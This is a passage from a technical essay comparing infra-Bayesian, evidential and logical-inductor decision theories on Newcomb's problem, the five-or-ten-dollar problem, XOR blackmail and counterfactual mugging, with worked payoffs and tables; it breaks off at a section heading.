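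The condition is stricter than this purpose requires, since the forbidden version of Newcomb's problem has a best policy, which is always to take one box. But the hard-coded environments fail there for another reason. Consider the environments in which Omega predicts that the agent will first take both boxes in round T. The first box is empty from the start, and an agent that always takes one box refutes the prediction only in round T. As T grows, these environments approach one in which the box is always empty and the agent never refutes the prediction. A closed set must contain this limit, so Murphy can choose it, and the agent then gets nothing even though it follows the policy that Omega is supposed to reward.

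### Is this evidential decision theory?

An evidential agent facing a perfect predictor also compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. It gives zero credence to the cases in which Omega is wrong, the same cases that Murphy avoids because of Nirvana. One might therefore suspect that infra-Bayesianism is evidential decision theory with its credences expressed in a different form.

Infra-Bayesian and evidential agents make the same choice in Newcomb's problem, as defenders of infra-Bayesianism concede. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe a program that takes one box when the predictor is accurate enough, and they write that an evidential agent does the same "for a different reason". Because the choice is the same, evidence that the reasons differ has to come from other problems.

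Evidential and infra-Bayesian agents act differently when they learn something before acting. In counterfactual mugging, the evidential agent refuses to pay, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still counts the branch in which the coin landed the other way. In XOR blackmail, the evidential agent pays when it should not. It chooses wrongly in both problems even though the predictor is perfect and the agent therefore gives zero credence to false predictions.

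Even in Newcomb's problem, only the evidential agent needs a probability for its own choice, because it conditions on that choice. The infra-Bayesian agent instead works out the worst case for each policy separately.

This affects LIDT, which takes that probability from a logical inductor's prices. If Omega runs the agent's program, it is provable each day that the first box is full exactly when the agent takes only that box. The inductor learns this pattern, but on any given day its prices may be slightly wrong. Suppose it prices each of the two impossible combinations, "takes one box, and it is empty" and "takes both, and the first is full", at 0.1 cents. If it prices taking one box at 50 cents, the box is full with probability 0.998 given that choice, and the agent expects $998,000 from it. But if it prices taking one box at only 0.1 cents, the combination with the empty box accounts for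 the entire price. The agent then expects nothing from taking one box and about $2,000 from taking both, so it takes both.

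## Five or ten dollars, and predictors no stronger than the agent

LIDT can go wrong in a much easier choice than Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent may take either $5 or $10, nobody predicts its choice, and its utility is the sum it takes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that some logical inductors lead such an agent to take $5 every day from some point onwards, because bets about the $10 never settle. Garrabrant's remedy is to make the agent experiment occasionally, but this causes new problems when the agent faces a predictor with no more computing power than its own.

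### Bets that never settle

The agent makes the choice every day, and takes $5 only if its conditional expectation for $5 is higher than the one for $10. Traders influence these expectations through conditional bets. For example, a trader might offer $4 for a claim to whatever the agent receives, on condition that the agent takes $10. If the agent takes $10, the trader gains $6. If it takes $5, the bet is cancelled. Traders can build such bets from ordinary shares, as Sam Eisenstat points out in the comments on Garrabrant's post. To bet on B given A at 40 cents, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.4 of a share of A. If A is false, all these shares are worthless. If A is true, the trader owes 40 cents, but also receives $1 if B is true.

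Garrabrant considers a logical inductor much like the one that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth. This trader spends all of it on conditional bets that hold the expectation for taking $5 at about $5 and the expectation for taking $10 at about zero. The agent compares the two and takes $5. The trader loses nothing on the bets conditional on $5, because they were accurate. The bets conditional on $10 were badly wrong, but they are void. The trader therefore gets its money back and can do the same the next day. (If the results of each day's choice arrive too late for this, the trader can use the same trick on a sparser sequence of days.)

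Better-informed traders cannot correct the price. They would pay a few cents for a claim worth $10, but their purchases are void too, so they never become rich enough to outbid the wealthy trader. No trader makes an unbounded profit, so the market satisfies the logical induction criterion even though the agent loses $5 a day forever.

This shows that the criterion alone does not guarantee good choices, but not that a typical logical inductor would fail in this way. The commenter William_S asked whether a trader with most of the wealth was representative of the difficulty. Eisenstat answered that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often resort to worst cases. Eisenstat expects problems found by studying worst cases to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but calls that a difficult question.

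Demski's later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues against trying to avoid the problem by giving the agent separate estimates of what each action would cause, not tied to conditional prices. If the agent's estimate of what an action would cause differs from its expectation conditional on taking that action, a bookmaker can exploit the difference with a set of bets (a Dutch book). But a conditional bet costs nothing when its condition fails, so this argument doesn't apply to an action that the agent is certain not to take. To keep its conditional expectations accurate, the agent has to take each action occasionally.

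### Exploration

Garrabrant's remedy adds two checks to the program, for some small number ε. If the price of "the agent takes $5" is below ε, the agent takes $5. If the price of "the agent takes $10" is below ε, it takes $10. Otherwise it compares conditional expectations as before.

Suppose $10 has the higher expectation. If the price of "the agent takes $5" falls below ε, the agent takes $5, so the share pays out and was worth buying. If the price is above ε, the agent takes $10 and the share was worth selling. The price therefore settles around ε, and no efficient trader can reliably predict which side of ε it will be on on a given day. The days when the agent takes $5 are effectively random to the inductor, so the agent can experiment without a separate source of randomness.

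The wealthy trader now loses money on its false bets. Suppose the agent usually takes $5 but takes $10 on one day in a hundred. A trader that sells one conditional claim to the $10 every day for almost nothing loses about $10 per hundred days. If it starts with $1,000, it goes bankrupt after roughly 10,000 days, and the better-informed traders then set the price.

Garrabrant's convergence result is that the lower density of days on which the agent takes $5 is at most ε. This means that, for any margin above ε, however small, the share of days so far on which the agent has taken $5 keeps returning to within that margin or below. This is slightly weaker than saying that the share settles there, and it gives no date by which the agent will have learned.

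William_S suggested adding traders rich enough to keep the price of every action above ε, without making the agent take the actions. Eisenstat replied that this would not hurt the wealthy trader, because its bets are void unless the agent actually takes the action, no matter how likely the market considered that action.

This is also a drawback of exploration. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions and explores in 0.1 per cent of them will take about ten actions that it considers bad, and any one of them could be disastrous.

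The agent can lose less by exploring less and less often. If it explores with probability 1/n on day n, it explores on average about 7.5 times in the first 1,000 days and about 14.4 times in the first million. The share of days on which it explores falls towards zero, but the number of explorations grows without limit. If the probability starts at one half and halves every day, the expected number of explorations is only one, and a wealthy trader may still have money left after all of them.

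Even with a suitable rate, proving that exploration never stops takes some work. The natural argument is that if it did stop, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling shares in "the agent explores today". *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* points out that this argument can fail if the market learns only much later whether the agent explored. The trader must then either keep selling and let its possible debts grow without limit, or sell so rarely that its total profit stays bounded, and neither counts as exploiting the market. A later update to the post resolves the difficulty by assuming that, on at least some days, the results arrive within a delay that an efficient program can calculate in advance. But no schedule of this kind protects the agent from an irreversible mistake, since it will still eventually try every action.

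### Repairing the toy case with logic

Eisenstat points out that the choice between $5 and $10 does not require exploration. Suppose the inductor's prices are propositionally consistent, meaning that they respect "and", "or" and "not" every day, not only in the limit. Suppose also that every sentence the deductive process has published has a price of $1. The sentence "if the agent takes $10, its utility is 10" follows directly from the definition of utility. Once it is published, "the agent takes $10 and its utility is not 10" has a price of zero, so "the agent takes $10 and its utility is 10" has the same price as "the agent takes $10". As long as that price is positive, the expected utility conditional on taking $10 is exactly 10, however small the price and however rich the hostile trader.

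The same repair would remove the small pricing errors that led the LIDT agent to take both boxes when Omega ran the agent's program, if the deductive process outputs the link between the program and the first box in time.

Agents that choose by searching for proofs can also be misled by false statements about actions they do not take. The usual safeguard is the "chicken rule", under which the agent takes any action that it can prove it won't take. Another commenter, cousin_it, said that an agent does not need this rule if it has a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program ever stops. The difficulty may therefore lie in approximating such an ideal agent with limited computing power.

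However, Eisenstat considers the $5 and $10 only an illustration. Logical inductors are meant for decisions in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action would lead to, or no proof exists, and it must generalise from experience instead. In those cases no published sentence determines the conditional price, so the agent again has to explore.

### When the agent's own market is the predictor

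Garrabrant considers it a larger problem that an exploring agent can take the same action in two ways. It may take $5 because $5 has the higher expected utility, or because the inductor's probability that it would do so fell below ε. The two can differ in how long the program runs and, more importantly, in how predictable the action is. So what the agent learns from exploring may be wrong for its deliberate choices.

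Garrabrant shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor. The agent again takes $5 or $10. Its utility is the number of dollars it takes plus 100 times the probability that its inductor assigns on that day to "the agent takes $5", all divided by 1,000. An agent that always takes $5 gets about 0.105, and one that always takes $10 gets about 0.010.

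The effect is easier to follow with a smaller bonus. Let the agent receive the sum it takes plus $10 times the price. If it always takes $5, the price approaches 1 and it gets about $15 a day. If it always takes $10, the price approaches 0 and it gets about $10 a day. An agent that explores on 1 per cent of days faces these payoffs:

| | It usually takes $5 (price 0.99) | It usually takes $10 (price 0.01) |
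|---|---|---|
| Takes $5 today | $14.90 | $5.10 |
| Takes $10 today | $19.90 | $10.10 |

Within each column, taking $10 pays $5 more. The inductor cannot predict which days are exploration days, so the price is the same whether or not the agent explores. An agent that usually takes $5 therefore finds that its rare experiments with $10 pay better, and it switches. As it switches, the price of "the agent takes $5" falls, and the agent's income drops from about $15 to about $10. Experiments with $5 now earn only $5.10, so it never switches back.

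A more powerful predictor that could foresee the exploration days would remove this difficulty. The agent would get $15 whenever it explored taking $5 and only $10 whenever it explored taking $10, so it would learn to take $5. Such a predictor would not remove Garrabrant's second obstacle, which arises when the agent has learned something that the predictor does not know.

Ordinary learning agents have the same problem without a logical inductor, so it is not peculiar to betting markets. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate the value of each action from experience and favour the action with the highest estimate. The paper proves that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which is one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that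 policy. Always taking $10 is ratifiable here, but always taking $5 is not, because an agent with that policy would gain $5 by taking $10 instead.

Exploration also undermines cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Garrabrant's LIDT agent plays against an opponent of similar computing power that tries to imitate it. While both usually cooperate, the agent earns 3 by cooperating. When it defects as an experiment, the opponent fails to predict this and cooperates, so the agent earns 4 and learns to defect. The opponent comes to expect defection and defects too, leaving both with 1. The agent's occasional experiments with cooperation then earn 0, so it keeps defecting. It treats the opponent's change of behaviour as independent of its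 own choice, although its own choices caused the change.

### Valuing whole policies

The wealthy trader cannot control an infra-Bayesian agent's choice, because the agent compares the guaranteed values of whole policies instead of expectations conditional on its actions. In the simple choice between $5 and $10, its hypothesis assigns an outcome of $5 to the policy of taking $5 and an outcome of $10 to the policy of taking $10, so the agent takes $10. This calculation does not depend on how likely the agent is to take $10, so the value does not become unreliable when the action is rare.

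This remains true if the hypothesis includes a prediction of the agent's policy, as in the supra-POMDPs of Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*. If LIDT is nearly certain that it will take $5, its estimate of the value of taking $10 can be manipulated. In a supra-POMDP, taking $10 would contradict the prediction that the agent will take $5, and so would incur no loss. The prediction can therefore only make taking $10 look better, which doesn't help Murphy.

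Aryal and colleagues implemented this kind of choice in a program. At every step the program applies the maximin rule to a list of candidate policies, including ones that randomise, and draws an action from the best one. In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 otherwise, and taking both boxes pays 1 more in either case. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1 and reads the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward is therefore

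10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The expected payoff rises with p, the probability of taking one box, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls with p if α is below 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 on average and always taking both earns 2. The program chose the best policy at each level of accuracy that Aryal and colleagues simulated.

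The same method gives the right answer when the predictor is a market. If the agent takes $5 with probability p and the price equals p, its expected income under the $10 bonus is 5p + 10(1 − p) + 10p = 10 + 5p dollars. This is highest when p is 1, so the agent always takes $5 and earns $15.

The comparison with LIDT is not quite fair, because Aryal and colleagues give their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, whereas Garrabrant's agent has to learn from experience how its income depends on its choices. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy says that a predictor that responds to the probability of a choice is hard for an agent to discover empirically. Kosoy thinks an incomplete model could describe such a predictor, but that the model would be relatively complex and hard to learn. Even in the simple choice, an infra-Bayesian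 agent that did not know what the second option paid would have to try it to find out. Its advantage is that it can evaluate an untried action correctly once it has the right hypothesis.

### A predictor slower than the agent

In the problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it completely. The predictor cannot simulate the agent in detail, but it understands the agent's decision theory and computing power in general terms. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* takes the problem from Gary Drescher and credits Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model of it.

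Suppose the agent simulates the predictor before choosing. It then knows what the predictor has done, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case. The predictor foresees this reasoning, so it leaves the first box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a slower agent that could not run the simulation might have received $1,000,000. Extra computing power thus seems to do harm. This is awkward for the dominant theories of rational choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) observes that these theories assume an agent can perform every relevant computation.

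Demski put a repeated version of the problem to Kosoy in the discussion of Finnveden's post. The predictor is much slower than the agent but satisfies the logical induction criterion or something similar. Demski feared that a learning agent would either settle on taking both boxes or never settle at all. While taking both boxes, the agent would expect more money from taking one if it used a model in which its choice controlled the prediction, but while taking one, it would expect more from taking both if it used a model in which its choice had no such influence.

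Kosoy answered that the outcome depends on how the predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will end up taking one box. A weak predictor is simple enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent will find out that taking one box for long enough causes the predictor to fill that box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the agent will end up taking both boxes.

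The simplest learning predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking only the first box then costs the agent $1,000 today and puts $1,000,000 in that box next time. This is worthwhile as long as a dollar at the next encounter is worth more than a tenth of a cent today. Demski pointed out that encounters might be so far apart, or the agent so impatient, that this condition fails. The agent would then take both boxes each time, although it would prefer to have been an agent that predictably takes one, and would commit to taking one next time if it could.

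Kosoy replied that an agent this impatient should take both boxes, because it prefers money now to more money later. Kosoy is interested in how agents perform as they discount the future less and less, since an agent that starts out ignorant and discounts steeply has no time to learn.

This did not look like a question of patience to Demski. If the agent and the predictor both have time to think before the first round, the predictor might be right from the start, and an agent that was going to take one box would earn more in that round. A patient agent can also do badly if it knows which round will be its last. It has no future reward to protect in that round, so it takes both boxes, and even a weak predictor can foresee this and leave the first box empty. If the first box will be empty in the last round anyway, the agent also gains nothing by taking one box in the round before, and the argument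 can be repeated for earlier rounds.

### Is the problem fair?

Kosoy doubted that an agent should have to do well against a predictor that only reads source code. Kosoy had once joked to Garrabrant about a "predictor" consisting of a single line of code that always defects, with a comment saying that it defects only because it knows the other player will. Nobody would blame an agent for failing to get this program to cooperate. The program is an extreme case of a weak predictor, and Kosoy suspected that less extreme cases might be absurd too. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak for the agent to care about, and was willing to replace the purely logical versions of the problem with versions about learning as tests.

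Vladimir Nesov, another participant, leaned towards Kosoy's view but thought the problem could help explain agents that compete to commit themselves first. A predictor that starts to scheme against an agent that can manipulate it becomes another agent with its own aims, and is no longer a predictor. Perhaps all it can do is give up, which also works as a commitment.

Kosoy also objected to Demski's assumption that the predictor is right in the first round even though the agent has far more computing power. Such an agent can simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. Kosoy also asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right. If it knew this from meeting many such predictors one after another, it would have learned that taking one box leads them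 to fill it, and it would take one box.

Kosoy and Demski agree that a patient agent should take one box when its choices affect later predictions. They disagree about whether an agent should also do well when its only relevant experience comes from its own reasoning about similar problems. Demski considers this the central case, because an agent may never have met a comparable predictor but may still be able to work out what to do from smaller examples.

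### Committing early

For such cases, Demski proposes that an agent commit early in its deliberation to taking one box and go on refining its probabilities afterwards. Even a much slower logical inductor could then predict the commitment. A LIDT agent, by contrast, calculates probabilities until the end and only then decides, when a slow predictor can no longer follow it. Demski acknowledges that committing early would not help against a predictor that responds only to actual past choices.

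The agent would also need to know that committing early is a good idea. Demski suggests that it spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller, randomly chosen problems of the same kind, in which two programs receive each other's source code and then play a game. Although the agent tries only to maximise its score in the game it is playing, it can still learn that deciding early and being predictable helps in some games. If it discovers this too late in the real game, it can probably do no better than take both boxes.

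Choosing how early to commit is difficult. Demski describes a scheme in which an agent with a logical inductor chooses its policy for day n after thinking only for a shorter time f(n), where f grows slowly. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, for example, the policy for day 1,000,000 depends on the prices of day 20. A slow predictor could easily reproduce those prices, but they may be useless, since the logical induction criterion does not constrain the prices of any particular day. A function that grows faster gives policies that are better informed but harder to predict. Demski regards this trade-off as a defect, because no principle of rationality yet determines which function to use.

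Kosoy found the idea of deciding early "sort of reasonable" and worked out a version for learning agents. It uses what Kosoy calls Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent is connected to a computer and chooses which programs to run on it. The agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against a predictor, which stands in for Omega. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state, including any random bits, and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds if the predictor has enough computing power to run each program the agent runs. Otherwise it may fail, in which case the predictor expects defection. The predictor then makes the same move it expects from the agent.

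The agent can then learn the incomplete hypothesis that if it cooperates and runs no programs that need a lot of computation, the predictor will cooperate too. With the earlier payoffs, this guarantees the agent 3 per round. If the predictor cannot be exploited, the agent can do no better, so it will converge to cooperation. It still has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, but it learns not to.

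Kosoy also lets the agent observe its own state, so that it can learn exactly how the predictor's moves depend on that state. The agent still cooperates, even though it could now work out the prediction before it acts and so might be expected to face the original problem again. The more exact hypothesis leaves the agent's state unspecified, so Murphy can choose a state in which the predictor defects, and the hypothesis guarantees only the payoff of 1 for mutual defection. An agent that looks for the best guarantee will therefore follow the simpler hypothesis and continue to cooperate. This works only if the agent's prior allows that merely running a program might have side effects on the world. Kosoy considers such a prior more realistic but acknowledges that it has a drawback.

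## XOR blackmail

Unlike Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail leads evidential and infra-Bayesian agents to different choices. A homeowner has heard a rumour that the house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. Suppose the chance of this is 1 per cent. A blackmailer who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter that asks for it. The blackmailer sends the letter only if exactly one of two statements is true: "there are no termites and you will pay", or "there are termites and you will not pay". The letter explains this rule. ("XOR" is the logical operation "one or the other but not both".)

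| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who would pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | Gets no letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Homeowner who would refuse | Gets no letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 |

A homeowner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000. Termites are equally likely in both cases, so the policy of paying costs an extra $990 on average without preventing any damage.

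The problem first appeared, with larger sums, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). An artificial agent that trades on the stock market sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can read its source code asks for $100 million under the same rule. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. The termite version comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky, signing as EY, objects to the word "blackmail" because the sender did not put the termites there and threatens nothing. The letter even benefits a homeowner who is known to refuse, because it is then a free and reliable warning of termites.

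### Why the evidential agent pays

The evidential agent compares paying with refusing after it reads the letter, which it knows to be true. If it pays, there can be no termites, so it expects to lose $1,000. If it refuses, there must be termites, so it expects to lose $1,000,000. It therefore pays. The rarity of termites does not affect this comparison, so the blackmailer could ask for $999,000 and still get it, even though the expected damage from termites was only $10,000 before the letter came.

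The blackmail can work on an evidential agent even if the blackmailer's predictions are sometimes wrong. Suppose the prediction is right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does and whether or not there are termites. Given the letter, the chance of termites is 50 per cent if the agent refuses and about 0.01 per cent if it pays, so it expects to lose $500,000 by refusing and about $1,100 by paying. With these sums, an evidential agent pays whenever the blackmailer's accuracy exceeds about 51.3 per cent.

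Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the "tickle defence", a standard defence of evidential theory, does not help here. It covers cases in which an action is only a symptom of something bad, and holds that an agent that knows its own inclinations well learns nothing more from the action itself, so the correlation disappears. But the letter links paying to the absence of termites however well the agent knows itself. Requiring that the agent still favour its choice once it is sure of making it does not help either, because an agent that is sure it will pay still prefers paying. The agent avoids paying only if it gives paying a probability of exactly zero, which leaves its expectation conditional on paying undefined. An exploring LIDT agent cannot do this, because exploration is meant to keep those probabilities above zero.

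MIRI used the problem in 2017 to balance a series of dilemmas in which evidential theory succeeds and causal theory fails. Philosophers have also used it in an older dispute. David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential theory "commends the ostrich as rational", because it recommends actions that bring good news without making anything better. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis but think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for his charge, because some theories that don't judge actions by the news they bring also recommend taking one box. They consider XOR blackmail better evidence, and offer their own case, which needs no exotic predictor.

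In their case, captors flip a coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. John then sees a light in each of two rounds, and forgets the first round before the second. The light is red with probability 0.9 if he is to be tortured and 0.1 if not. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red, and he knows he will decide the same way each time. If he does not pay, a red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. Paying makes red weaker evidence, so the chance he assigns to torture falls to between 50 and 90 per cent. The evidential agent therefore pays to weaken its own evidence about a coin that has already landed. Unlike the termite calculation, this argument depends on a disputed view of how to update after memory loss, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge.

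### Two reasons to refuse

The causal agent refuses to pay because paying cannot remove termites. After reading the letter, it uses the same probability of termites to evaluate both actions, and paying costs $1,000 more.

An agent following Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory, functional decision theory, also refuses. The agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, including when others predict its choice. Suppose the causal and functional agents have both refused and found termites. The causal agent reasons that if it had paid, it would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000. But the letter would then have been false, which the problem rules out. The functional agent reasons that if it had paid, the blackmailer would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, and the termites would have been there anyway.

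The causal agent loses money when the threat is real. In a companion problem from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases it only if sure that the agent will pay. Paying is cheaper once the virus is out, so the causal agent would pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An infra-Bayesian agent would refuse to pay. If Murphy predicts that it will refuse, the researcher does not release the virus and the agent loses nothing. If Murphy predicts that it will pay, its refusal contradicts the prediction, and again it loses nothing. A policy of paying has a worst-case loss of $100 million.

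### The infra-Bayesian calculation

XOR blackmail fits the same kind of supra-POMDP as Newcomb's problem, in which Murphy chooses a prediction and any contradiction removes probability mass. The loss is 0 if the agent loses nothing, 0.001 if it loses $1,000, and 1 if it loses $1,000,000.

| | Murphy predicts payment | Murphy predicts refusal | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 (mass of 0.01 missing) | 0.01099 |
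| Agent refuses | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 (mass of 0.99 missing) | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

If Murphy predicts refusal but the agent's policy is to pay, there are two cases. With probability 0.99 there are no termites, so no letter comes. The agent never has to act, so nothing contradicts the prediction, and the loss is 0. With probability 0.01 there are termites and the letter comes. The agent then pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this 0.01 of probability mass is removed. The remaining contribution has a total mass of 0.99 and an expected loss of 0. Murphy does better by correctly predicting payment, which gives an expected loss of 0.01099.

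If Murphy has predicted payment and the agent refuses, the letter comes with probability 0.99, and the refusal removes all of that probability mass. In the remaining 0.01, there are termites and no letter, and the loss is 1. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.01 under either prediction, so its worst-case expected loss is also 0.01, which makes it the better policy.

In Newcomb's problem, a false prediction removes all the mass, so it never hurts the agent. In XOR blackmail, it removes only the mass on the branch where the letter arrives, and the other branch keeps its ordinary losses. Murphy still gains nothing by predicting that an agent who pays will refuse, because the agent happens to lose nothing on the branch that remains.

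A change to the rules can make a false prediction worthwhile for Murphy. Suppose the blackmailer also takes $20,000 from every termite-free homeowner it expects to refuse. Paying is now the better policy, and a correctly predicted payer still has a loss of 0.01099. But if Murphy predicts refusal, the payer's loss is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, because the missing 1 per cent only slightly reduces the $20,000 loss. The agent therefore rates paying at almost twice its true loss, although it still pays because refusing has a worst loss of 0.0298. Infinite reward for contradictions would have deterred Murphy, however small the chance of one. With missing mass, repetition mostly deters Murphy instead, because each false prediction removes 1 per cent of the mass of the entire history, including the losses from every other round. If the agent minimises its average loss over many rounds, Murphy can gain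 from a false prediction only in about the last 80 rounds, and only while no termites have appeared. As the number of rounds grows, these gains affect the average less, so the agent's rating of paying approaches the true loss.

The infra-Bayesian agent must still refuse after it receives the letter, and whether it does depends on how it updates. Suppose it conditioned each of Murphy's options on the letter and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. Paying would then have a loss of 0.001 if Murphy had predicted payment and 0 if Murphy had predicted refusal, for a worst case of 0.001. Refusing would have a loss of 0 under the first prediction and 1 under the second, for a worst case of 1. The agent would therefore pay, as the evidential agent does.

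The infra-Bayesian update instead leaves the letter with its original mass, which is 0.99 if Murphy predicted payment and 0.01 if Murphy predicted refusal. It also keeps the losses from the branch without a letter, which are 0.01 and 0 respectively. Paying then has a worst loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099, and refusing has a worst loss of 0.01. These losses are the same as before the letter came, so the agent still refuses. In this problem, it therefore differs from the evidential agent in how it updates on the letter, not in how it treats false predictions.

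### What an LIDT agent learns

LIDT compares conditional expectations, as evidential decision theory does, but it has to learn them. We can derive its behaviour from its choice rule if we assume that the agent faces the problem every day, reads any letter before consulting its prices, and occasionally, at random, tries the action it does not prefer.

If the blackmailer foresees the agent's experiments, every letter is true, so the agent finds termites whenever it refuses to pay and never when it pays. It learns to expect a loss of $1,000 from paying and $1,000,000 from refusing, so it pays. More experience does not correct this, because the blackmailer sends no letter on days when the house has no termites and the agent would refuse. An agent that experiments on 1 per cent of days refuses a letter only about once in 10,000 days, always with termites in the house.

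If the blackmailer foresees only the agent's deliberate choices, the agent learns to refuse. As long as the agent usually pays, a letter comes on every day without termites. When it experiments by refusing, it keeps its $1,000 and still finds no termites, so it switches to refusing. After that, letters come only on days with termites. If the agent experiments by paying, it loses $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so it continues to refuse.

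In Garrabrant's prisoner's dilemma, experiments that the opponent could not foresee taught the LIDT agent to defect. Here they save it from paying.

A little foresight by the blackmailer is enough to undo this. Suppose the blackmailer foresees 10 per cent of the experiments, independently of whether the house has termites. If the agent usually pays, about 0.11 per cent of the letters it refuses as an experiment come when the house has termites. Its expected loss from refusing is then about $1,120, so it keeps paying. The break-even point is about 9 per cent of experiments foreseen. An agent that usually refuses is even easier to mislead. It starts to prefer paying once more than one in a thousand of its experimental payments coincides with a termite-free house, which happens if the blackmailer foresees more than about one experiment in 100,000. Between these two levels of foresight, neither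 usually paying nor usually refusing can last.

The problem as stated does not mention the agent's experiments. If the letter can never be false, the blackmailer must foresee them, and the agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible blackmailer only to simplify the exposition, and consider it trivial to substitute a fallible one. The substitution is trivial for an evidential agent that is told the blackmailer's accuracy, but not for an LIDT agent. A blackmailer who errs on 1 per cent of days might miss all of the LIDT agent's experiments or none of them, and the agent's choice depends on which.

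Garrabrant's actual exploration rule complicates the problem even when the blackmailer foresees everything, because it makes the agent refuse whenever its price for "the agent refuses" is below ε. If the agent were disposed to pay every day, it would pay whenever it received a letter, that price would fall below ε, and the rule would make it refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and usually sends nothing, so the agent rarely observes its own refusals. If its prices match what it observes, refusals must make up a share ε of its answers to letters. But the agent receives a letter with probability only 0.01 on a day when it would refuse, compared with 0.99 on a day when it would pay. It must therefore be disposed to refuse on half of all days if ε is 1 per cent, and on about 92 per cent of them if ε is 10 per cent. This saves it money, but for a bad reason, since it refuses because it is nearly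 certain that it will pay.

Demski's scheme in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which chooses a policy from early prices, would remove the dependence on how the blackmailer predicts experiments. The policy settles in advance how to answer a letter, so the agent compares average losses over all days, including those without a letter. If the blackmailer foresees the agent's experiments, paying costs $990 a day more than refusing. If not, paying costs $990 a day more while the agent usually pays and $10 a day more while it usually refuses. Refusing is better in every case, but the agent will see this only if its early prices are already accurate enough to show that termites are equally common under both policies.

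## Counterfactual mugging, with a coin and with an unknown computation

Judging whole policies saves an agent money in XOR blackmail, but in counterfactual mugging it makes the agent hand over money that it can no longer win back. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules, and the coin has landed heads.

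| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. An agent that updates on heads compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. Omega foresees this, so the agent gets nothing on tails either.

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in 2009. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure but without a supernatural predictor. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's payoff gives him a reason to be honest. If Alice has a low card, showing it reduces p to zero and costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she loses $1 whenever her card is high,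 an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card, Bob says 0.5 every time and she loses 25 cents. Alice should therefore keep a low card hidden and accept the loss of 25 cents, because the same policy reduces what she would have lost with a high card. If Bob understands how Alice thinks, he plays the role of Omega.

An LIDT agent that faces the coin version every day, and counts only that day's money, learns to refuse. When it pays as an experiment on heads days, it loses $100 and gets nothing in return. If Omega foresees the experiments, an agent that pays as an experiment 1 per cent of the time earns $49.50 a day from them on average, because on 1 per cent of tails days Omega sees that it would have paid. But the rewards arrive on tails days, when the agent has no choice to make, so they are never included in the expectations it compares on heads days.

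### The offset

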